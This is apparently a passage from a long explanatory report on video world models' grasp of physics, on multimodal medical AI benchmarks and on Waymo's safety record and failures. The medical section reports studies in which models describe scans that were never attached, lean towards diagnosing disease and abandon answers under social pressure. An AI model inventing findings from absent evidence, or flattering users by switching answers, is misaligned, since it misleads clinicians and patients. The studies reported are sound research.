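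People judged 96.44% of the videos correctly, by majority vote of three judges, while guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.51%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video, scored 55.63% when asked questions about each clip. The model scores are generous, because Bordes and colleagues tried most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best result. On an older version of the test with simple scenes, the original V-JEPA had scored 98.30%. It had evidently learned something about objects from watching video, but this ability did not carry over to scenes with moving cameras, realistic lighting and objects hidden for longer. Training V-JEPA 2 on much more video did little to correct this lack of robustness.

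Video generators may encode more about physics than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that their internal activity contains a signal of whether a real video is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the same physical laws. The paper calls this surprising because developers don't train these generators to predict events or follow physical laws.

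### Continuing a real experiment

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) introduced the Physics-IQ test, which uses films of 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. A video model receives the opening of the film and a written description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos.

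The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and the similarity between the two takes sets the maximum score. If the areas of movement in the two real takes overlap by 80%, and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 40%, that part of the score is 0.5. The researchers use this maximum in place of a human score because people can't film what they imagine. A generated video with plausible physics can still score low if it differs from what was filmed.

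The project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, lists 29.5% as the best early result. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a score of 62.64 for the generator MAGI-1, which received the opening seconds as video and used V-JEPA 2's prediction error to steer and select its output. When MAGI-1 received only a still image, it scored 37.39. A still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of the difference probably comes from what the generator was shown rather than what it had learned.

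Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. After corrections, six models that generate video from a still image scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 15.7 with the old descriptions and 26.5 with the new ones, largely because the new wording stopped it from moving the camera. An earlier version of Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the old descriptions in a single run in October 2025. Differences of this size reflect how well a model follows instructions more than how well it has learned physics.

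Prompts can also give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has learned how apples behave or is following a prompt that says the apple falls. Rädsch and colleagues therefore tried to describe each set-up without saying how it would turn out.

Combining the two designs gave the best 2026 result on the corrected test. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used V-JEPA 2 to choose one of three videos that a generator, MiniMax-H3, made for each experiment. Choosing at random averaged 40.59, and choosing the video with V-JEPA 2's lowest prediction error scored 42.88. Some scenes are easy to predict whatever happens in them, so the researchers compared the error on each video with the error on still frames from it. This and some finer adjustments raised the score to 44.47.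 V-JEPA 2 can therefore recognise better physics to some extent, but even with its help the generated videos are less than halfway to matching a second take.

*The Flip Test* (2026) tests models on pairs of nearly identical opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as two pictures of the same stack of blocks with the top block slightly further over the edge in one. Random guessing would get both outcomes right 25% of the time. None of the 11 models scored above 5.3% on simulated scenes, and the best result on real scenes was 31.3%, by Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1. The simulated scores are so far below chance that the models must usually have produced the same kind of ending for both pictures. They seem to have continued the type of scene shown, regardless of the detail that decided the outcome.

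### Results and announcements

LeCun left Meta to start AMI, which builds JEPA-style models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. He expects its first uses to be in controlling factories, engines and other complex systems. According to The Next Web, he told a conference in Paris that AMI's video models can already spot when something impossible happens on screen. The article gives no score, and performance may depend on the type of scene, since the original V-JEPA did this almost perfectly in simple scenes but barely better than chance in realistic ones. A result on Meta's *Leaderboard*, which ranks public submissions on IntPhys 2 and two related tests against human scores, would be good evidence for the claim. V-JEPA 2's results can't be used instead, because that model is Meta's.

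Outside researchers have tested several other companies' models. *The Flip Test* included two of Nvidia's Cosmos3 models, which the company offers for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and two models designed to predict the results of robot movements. None of the four scored above 5.3% on the simulated pairs either. A smaller Cosmos3 model scored 29.1 on the corrected Physics-IQ, which placed it in the middle of the six generators.

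### Adding the actions

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that researchers use "world model" inconsistently. In the older sense, a world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, so a system can use it to test plans before carrying them out. A video generator that takes only a picture and a caption is not a world model in this sense, because it doesn't take actions as input.

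The Physics-IQ paper argues that a model that only watches video faces a "nearly impossible task" in telling correlation from causation, because it can't see the effects of its own interventions, as a child with toys can. This claim is too strong, because film, like text, records other people's interventions, such as a cook heating a pan. But film often fails to show what the person did separately from what happened next. If a game character moves left on screen, the player may have pressed a button, or the floor may have been moving, and the pictures alone may not show which. If the recording includes the button presses, a network can compare similar scenes with and without the press.

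Games are convenient for training these models because the computer logs every input exactly. In 2024, researchers at Google built GameNGen, a diffusion model of the shooting game *Doom*. They trained a program to play the game, recorded its screen and key presses, and trained the model to generate each frame from the recent frames and key presses. People could then play the generated game at 20 frames a second. The model's input covered only about the last three seconds, so it could not reliably track things that had been off the screen for longer.

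The choice of recordings matters as much as the labels. Good players jump over pits, so footage of them rarely shows what happens when a player doesn't jump. The medical records in Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example had the same kind of bias. GameNGen's developers recorded their game-playing agent throughout its training, including the early period when it played badly, which gave the model a wider range of actions to learn from.

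Models can sometimes learn without labels. Kang and colleagues mention Genie, a 2024 Google DeepMind model that works out a game's controls from unlabelled footage. Genie had to represent each change between frames with one of eight codes, which came to work like the buttons on a controller. This method suits simple platform games, where the character's movement is most of what the model can't predict from the picture. In video of a crowded street, where many things move independently, it would be harder to tell which changes come from the person holding the camera.

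After V-JEPA 2 was trained on video, its predictions did not account for what an agent might do, so Assran and colleagues added actions to the model. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, including successes and failures. Seven numbers describe each action: how far the gripper moves in three directions, how it turns, and how much it opens or closes. The predictor learns to predict the representation of the next frame after a given action.

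An operator gives the model a picture of the goal. The software samples hundreds of possible actions, predicts the result of each, and repeats the search around the most promising ones. The robot carries out the best action, and the software plans again from the new scene, taking about 16 seconds each time. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, robot arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials.

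V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot film. Its results suggest that watching can supply most of what a system needs to represent a scene, and a little data about actions can then connect the scene to movement. Octo, an earlier robot model trained to imitate over a million recorded robot movements, succeeded with the cup only 15% of the time. However, the two models use entirely different methods, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the video contributed.

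The robot's task was also quite limited. To have it pick up and place an object, the operator had to supply extra pictures of the intermediate steps. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the robot's base was often out of view and the model then couldn't tell which direction a movement would take. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

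V-JEPA 2 and GameNGen suggest that a model can learn the consequences of actions without choosing its own experiments. Both learned from recordings of someone or something else acting. Unlike ordinary video, these recordings came with a record of the actions and included examples of actions that went wrong.

Even with a complete record of the actions, video leaves out physical properties that a camera can't see. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball and a gap were almost the same width, the images did not show clearly whether the ball would fit, and the generator produced convincing videos with the wrong outcome. Similarly, an empty suitcase and a full one can look the same until somebody tries to lift them, and a sensor in a robot's hand would register the difference in weight before a camera did.

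## Medical models that read scans and records together

A doctor reading a chest X-ray usually knows something else about the patient, and the two together can settle what neither settles alone. Cloudy patches in the lungs may come from an infection or a failing heart, and a fever has many possible causes, but a patient with both probably has pneumonia. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, calls this synergy. Two sources can also be redundant, when they carry the same information, or one can hold unique information that the other lacks. A system can use unique information just by checking each source in turn. The integration gap is about synergy, which is harder to use.

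Medicine is a good place to look for evidence on whether multimodal data makes AI more general. Hospitals keep scans, notes and blood tests on the same patients, and specialist exams include picture questions that doctors have also answered, so models can be compared with them.

### Joining a scan to a record

The simplest method is late fusion. Engineers build one model for scans and another for records, and a small final model combines their outputs. If the scan model puts the chance of a relapse at 60% and the records model puts it at 30%, the final model learns how much weight to give each. It doesn't receive most of the detail in the scans and records, so it can't learn that a certain shadow matters only in patients with a fever. Early fusion feeds everything into one model from the start. That model can learn such combinations, but it probably needs data from more patients. In *Artificial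 intelligence-based algorithm for predicting outcomes in early-stage lung cancer*, late fusion did better than early fusion.

Language models that accept images usually put images and text into one sequence. An encoder turns patches of the scan into lists of numbers, much as V-JEPA 2's does with blocks of video. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the projection layer that converts those lists into the form the model uses for words. The model then processes image and word tokens together, and any token can affect how it treats the others. Spiegel objected to joining separately built parts in this way, but the design still allows synergy.

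In practice the words tend to dominate. According to *When Language Overrules* (2025), the language part has usually learned from trillions of tokens and the image encoder from far less. The training objective also gives the model little reason to look at the picture, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show by comparing the best possible model that reads the picture with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference between their average training errors is

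H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

Here Q is the question, V is the picture and A is the answer. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the picture adds once the question is known. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the picture always determines the answer. If both answers are equally likely given the question alone, a model that ignores the picture loses 1 bit of information per question. If the question already makes one answer 90% likely, the model loses 0.47 bits, and at 99% it loses only 0.08. Training data also pair each question with its own picture, so the model never learns how to respond when the picture is blank or belongs to another patient.

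### Taking the picture away

Researchers can check how much a model depends on a picture by asking the same questions without it and comparing both scores with chance. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six models this way. Its hardest set was 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20%, or 35 questions, right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 116 right with the pictures and 66 without them. The pictures therefore added 50 correct answers, and something in the text added 31 beyond chance.

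Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report a simpler figure in *Mirage*, accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average over six benchmarks. This ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On GPT-5's 175 questions the ratio is 57%, but it falls to 38% after subtracting the 35 correct answers expected from guessing from both scores. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would still have a ratio of 71%.

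Even so, luck doesn't account for 31 of the correct answers, and the answer options partly explain them. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to exactly 20%. Perhaps the original wrong options had hinted at the right one, or perhaps the model had met these published questions in training and recognised them by their options. Shuffling the options also lowered its score by about six points.

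Asadi and colleagues showed how well a model can score using such hints alone. They fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model could not process images, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

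Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 286 picture questions from Polish specialist exams, also with five options. In 140 of them, the answer depends almost entirely on the picture. In the other 146, the text gives much of the clinical information, although the researchers judged that all but 15 also need the picture. The table shows the results alongside those for GPT-5.

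| Questions | Model | Correct with picture | Correct without picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), 1,141 | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM, 743 | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, 175 that need the picture | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Polish exams, 146 with informative words | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Polish exams, 140 that depend on the picture | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 54.3% |

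Images matter most when the text gives little information. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues marked the JAMA questions as mostly answerable from the text, which partly explains why accuracy on them dropped only slightly without the images.

The 146 Polish questions come closest to testing synergy, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered only five more of them correctly with the pictures than without. The model may combine words and pictures poorly, or the questions may depend on the pictures less than the researchers thought. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the model's score of 81% without pictures left little room for improvement and nobody gave the doctors the same questions without pictures.

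GPT-5.6 Sol beat the doctors on the questions for which Pokrywka and colleagues had human answers, scoring 78% to their 70% on questions with pictures and 87% to 70% on text-only questions. Letting it reason before answering added almost eight points on the text-only questions and about one on the picture questions. In November, *Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found the same pattern across many models. Larger models were better mainly at text, and reasoning did not close the gap in reading images. In its comparison, the later GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51% on 13 private benchmarks from hospitals and other institutions. That is ordinary accuracy, which doesn't measure how much of the score came from the images.

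### Changing the picture

A model that can answer without a picture may still use one when it has it, so swapping the picture tests this better than removing it. Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Gu and colleagues read this as a failure to integrate words and images, though they note that the new pictures may have been harder. But both models still chose the new correct answer about half the time, when random guessing would have scored 20%. The words had not changed, so the models could not have done this by ignoring the pictures.

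Asadi and colleagues also found evidence that models use images. They took MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions from 30 subjects, and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 still answered 67% of the remaining 428 questions correctly. On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, the same filter cut GPT-5.1's score from 62% to 15%. That is worse than random guessing among five options, so the filter probably kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and the 15% exaggerates how badly the model reads microscope images.

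Multimodal models did worse on chest X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then swapped each X-ray for one that made the opposite answer correct. One multimodal model said yes whatever the image. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. On questions that required the image, the best multimodal system beat the text-only model by only 10.4 points.

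### Findings from scans that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 subject areas, and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time instead of saying that it was missing. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails in a hospital, the doctor may therefore receive a plausible report on a scan that the model never had.

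Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to answer directly doubled the rate at which it treated blank or wrong images as evidence, from 45% to 90%. Exams also encourage models to answer without evidence, because they give no marks for declining. When Gu and colleagues removed the pictures from the 175 questions, GPT-4o often refused to answer, as a careful doctor would, and scored 3.4%.

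A model may notice that an image is missing and answer anyway. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model answered 60 questions from an Italian state medical exam with a blank image in place of the real one. It remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only 4 to 6. When the researchers told it that other people agreed on a different answer, it changed its answer 98% of the time with the blank image and 94% of the time with the real one. A user therefore couldn't tell from how firmly the model held to its answer whether it had seen the real image.

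Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove the fault by retraining. They paired each of 3,000 questions with its proper picture, a blank picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. For the last three, the correct response was to decline to answer. They retrained ten open models this way, after a preliminary step that taught each model to match questions with pictures. Before training, the models treated blank or wrong images as evidence between 45% and 88% of the time, and afterwards between 3% and 18%. Training one model without the blank and wrong pictures was much less effective. Using the proper pictures alone raised its rate to 96%, and teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about proper pictures left the rate at 77%.

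Along with this gain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined more often on proper pictures. The rate rose from about 3% to an average of 15% across four training runs. The model also still accepted 24% of wrong pictures of the same kind as the proper one, such as another patient's X-ray. Accuracy barely changed on HallusionBench, a separate test of whether answers depend on the picture, so there is little sign that learning when to decline also taught the models to see better.

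Most of the inflated scores come from exams that reward answering from the text, and most of the invented findings come from training that barely penalizes ignoring the picture, so these results don't support the view that the models cannot integrate words and images. A lack of multimodal data doesn't explain these failures either, since all the models had learned from pictures and words together. The models did better with 9,000 examples in which somebody deliberately changed the picture and kept the question the same. In terms of the two coin machines, that is a small supply of interventional data. The exams and training don't fully account for the poor results on chest X-rays, where part of the failure is that the models don't see well enough for the image to override the text.

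### What a second source adds

Systems built for one medical task avoid the exam problem, because their developers can train the same system with and without each data source. Most developers report an AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Combining scans with records often improves predictions only slightly. In *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes*, a model that used CT scans alone had an AUC of 0.772, and adding patients' records raised it to 0.782. *Deep Learning Predicts Imminent Tumor Progression in Advanced Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* reports a rise from 0.71 to 0.75 on its internal test when the researchers added blood markers and tumour measurements to features from CT scans. *Prospective validation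 of multimodal risk stratification using clinical and quantitative imaging features* found no gain in a group of patients after surgery for a slipped disc. Records alone gave 0.939, and adding computer analysis of the scans gave 0.937. Those records already included doctors' standard measurements from the scans, so the extra analysis was probably redundant.

Some gains are larger. A system described in *Clinical AI in Radiology* detected cachexia, the severe wasting that often comes with cancer, with 77% accuracy from clinical and imaging data, and 85% once its developers added laboratory results and symptoms from doctors' notes. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that comparing such figures between studies is risky because the patients, outcomes and validation methods differ. Many of the studies also analyze past records. Models can perform worse in new hospitals.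 One in *Artificial intelligence meets small cell lung cancer* predicted long-term survival with an AUC of 0.744 from clinical data and tissue slides, but only 0.604 on patients from outside the original group.

Eye care has some of the best evidence from practice. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a study of 600 patients with diabetes at a community hospital. Ophthalmologists found 45 patients who needed a referral using photographs of the retina, and 75 when they also had a second kind of scan, which shows the retina in cross-section. An AI system found 53 with photographs alone and 85 with both. The second scan helped, but it seems to have done so by adding unique information, since it detects a swelling that the photograph can miss. Referring every patient with a problem on either scan would have been enough to get this benefit.

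The same review covers DeepDR-LLM, which combines retinal photographs with medical history, physical examination and laboratory results. With its help, primary care doctors' accuracy in spotting diabetic eye disease that needs a referral rose from 81.0% to 92.3%. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* reports that DeepDR-LLM's developers then built EyeFM and tested it in a double-masked randomised trial.

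Diagnosis by conversation is at an earlier stage. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Google's system AMIE diagnosed simulated patients from a conversation together with images and documents, and was more accurate than primary care doctors. Both AMIE and the doctors did worse when they misread the images, which suggests that their diagnoses depended on them. AMIE has since been tested in a real clinic, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had no comparison group, so it couldn't properly compare AMIE's diagnoses with doctors'.

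The DeepDR-LLM study compared doctors who had the assistant with doctors who did not. It shows that the assistant helps, but one that used only the photographs might have helped as much. A trial could settle this by giving some of the doctors the same assistant without access to the patients' records.

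## Driverless cars and the limits of data from one task

Unlike the medical models, which learned from scans and records that hospital staff had collected, a driverless car collects its own data. Several kinds of sensor record the street all day, and when the car brakes or turns, they record the result within a second or two. This is the fourth grade of access to data, physical action with feedback. If real-world, multimodal data were enough to make a system general, or even robust, driverless cars should be showing signs of it by now.

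Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in driverless cars in the United States. It has about 4,000 vehicles and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The cars are still narrow AI because they can only drive, and only on roads that Waymo has already mapped.

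### Three sensors and one road

A Waymo car has cameras, lidar and radar. The cameras record colour, lettering and lights, and only they can distinguish a red signal from a green one, but the software has to infer distance from their images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled about 60 metres there and back, so the object is about 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves, which get through rain and fog better. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the object's speed towards or away from the car.

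Much of what the sensors record is redundant. Suppose the camera software places the car in front at 40 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and the radar places it at 43 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

(40/16 + 43/1) / (1/16 + 1) ≈ 42.8 metres.

The typical error of this estimate is 0.97 metres, barely smaller than the radar's alone. The second sensor is useful mainly when the first one fails, such as when a low sun blinds the camera.

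Combining sensors sometimes gives a car information that no single sensor provides. If a bus has a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on its side, the camera image appears to show a person in the road, while the lidar detects a flat panel moving at 20 miles an hour. Either reading alone would be misleading or useless, but the car can use both to identify an advertisement. The picture questions in medical exams struggled to test this synergy, which a car needs in ordinary traffic.

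Tesla relies on cameras alone. It argues that people drive by sight, and that extra sensors add cost and produce conflicting readings that the software must resolve. Because one company combines three kinds of data and the other uses one, the comparison looks like a natural experiment on the integration gap.

But the companies differ in too many other ways. Most Teslas on the road have a driver who must supervise the software and take over when it goes wrong, so their crash record reflects the driver as well as the cameras. Their owners also take them almost anywhere, while Waymo chooses its cities and maps them first. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports about driver-supervised systems, but attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile.

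Crash rates per mile would help, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, point out that Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but can't show how often each company's cars crash. Tesla's own driverless taxi, the Cybercab, is too new to provide a clear answer. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into it a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A cleaner test would train one company's software with and without lidar and compare the two versions on the same roads.

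### From the road back to the software

A Waymo car doesn't learn while it drives. The cars record what happens, and engineers search the recordings for difficult moments, retrain the software on them, test the new version and send it to the fleet. When Waymo corrected a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses, it updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA.

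This loop gives Waymo more feedback than a system trained once on a fixed dataset gets, but it has two limits. A robotaxi can't run a red light to find out what would happen, so its records contain few examples of bad decisions and their results. The records also show only how other road users reacted to what the car did. To find out how they would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, engineers need a simulator in which road users respond to the car's actions.

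By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and billions more in simulation, according to Martechvibe. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

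Reconstruction works only for recorded events. To simulate others, Waymo built the Waymo World Model, which it announced in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, The Decoder reports, but Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of video. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings that match Waymo's own sensors. Engineers describe a scene or specify how the car should drive, and the model generates what the sensors would record. Waymo's (2026) examples include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

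This complicates the claim that AI needs contact with the world. Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, used recorded video of other things to cover what its own sensors had missed. It needed variety, which a fleet of taxis is bad at collecting. It is less certain that the generated scenes work. Video generators often get physics wrong, so a generated flood may look right but behave wrongly when a car drives into it. The Decoder notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

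### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers, most recently for the 271.3 million miles the cars had driven without a driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records for the same areas, adjusting those records for where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes.

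On this basis, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. The greatest improvement was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles compared with an expected 404. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the expected number, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

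Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but outside work broadly supports them. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo has to report even scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so they read each crash report and counted only crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Austin was the exception, at 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

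Some critics quoted by Infobae say the comparison favors Waymo because the average human-driven car is older and may lack automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Teoh and colleagues note that about half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This makes the injury figures look somewhat better, but it can't explain the lower number of crashes.

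On ordinary city streets, the cars drive more safely than people do on average. The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. The figures can't show how the cars would handle conditions they seldom meet.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to show whether it causes fewer of them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the scale of the problem in 2016. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that a fleet is safer than human drivers, that probability must be no more than 5% for a fleet only as safe as they are. Solving e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives

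m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ.

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death. If a death occurs, the fleet needs more miles, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would often have one death or none over that distance. The requirement also depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national rate of 1.34 for 2022, but that includes motorways and country roads. For city streets, Teoh and colleagues collected human records with 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

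| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal event | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
| 1.34 deaths | 224 million | 354 million | 470 million |
| 2.2 fatal-crash involvements, city streets | 136 million | 216 million | 286 million |

The last row is the fairest to Waymo, since it covers the same kind of road and counts crashes regardless of fault. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only one, that would be enough to show that they are safer, but two would fall just short. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says that it hasn't driven enough miles to do so. Teoh and colleagues found none in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

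The formula also assumes that the same driver covers all the miles, but Waymo's figures combine many versions of the software. Strictly speaking, the count should restart with each update that changes how the cars drive. No company could do that, because its software would be years out of date before the count was finished.

Unusual situations raise a related problem. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a sofa on the road or a police officer directing traffic against the signals, and each kind turns up once in 100 million miles. Odd events as a whole would be common, since a car would meet one every 10,000 miles. Yet after 271 million miles, the fleet would still not have met about 660 of the kinds, since e^(−2.71) is about 0.066. It would meet about 260 of those for the first time in the next 50 million miles, which is roughly what the fleet drove between April and June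 2026. The number of kinds and their frequency are invented, but they illustrate what engineers call the long tail. More driving only slowly reduces the number of kinds the fleet hasn't met, and those that remain tend to be the rarest.

### Buses, cones, water and dead signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. NHTSA describes a defect in which a car could pass the bus after first slowing or stopping. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

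The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until the correction on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That suggests an update introduced the fault or made it worse, although schools in Atlanta date their own count of violations from May. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing the correction, the NHTSA official Tanya Topka cited 19 incidents in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school times, as the Austin school district had requested. Education Week (2026) reports that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board had begun its own investigation.

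In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the correction. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA has not yet established a cause, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways. The company offered freeway rides from late 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars had driven into closed lanes. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to the recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

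Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

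Waymo also paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had published its generated scene of a flooded street three months earlier, so being able to generate a rare event evidently doesn't mean the cars have been taught to handle it.

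The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a different sort of failure. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. It said so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. This is the company's explanation, not an official finding.

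A power cut would confuse human drivers too, but in many different ways, and most would work out something to do. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a situation that stops one is likely to stop the rest. The formula for miles without a death assumes that bad events are independent, but cars with the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day.

The cars can have these failures and still have low crash rates. Nobody was hurt when they entered the closed lanes near Burlingame, and passing a school bus doesn't count in the crash figures unless the car hits someone. Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

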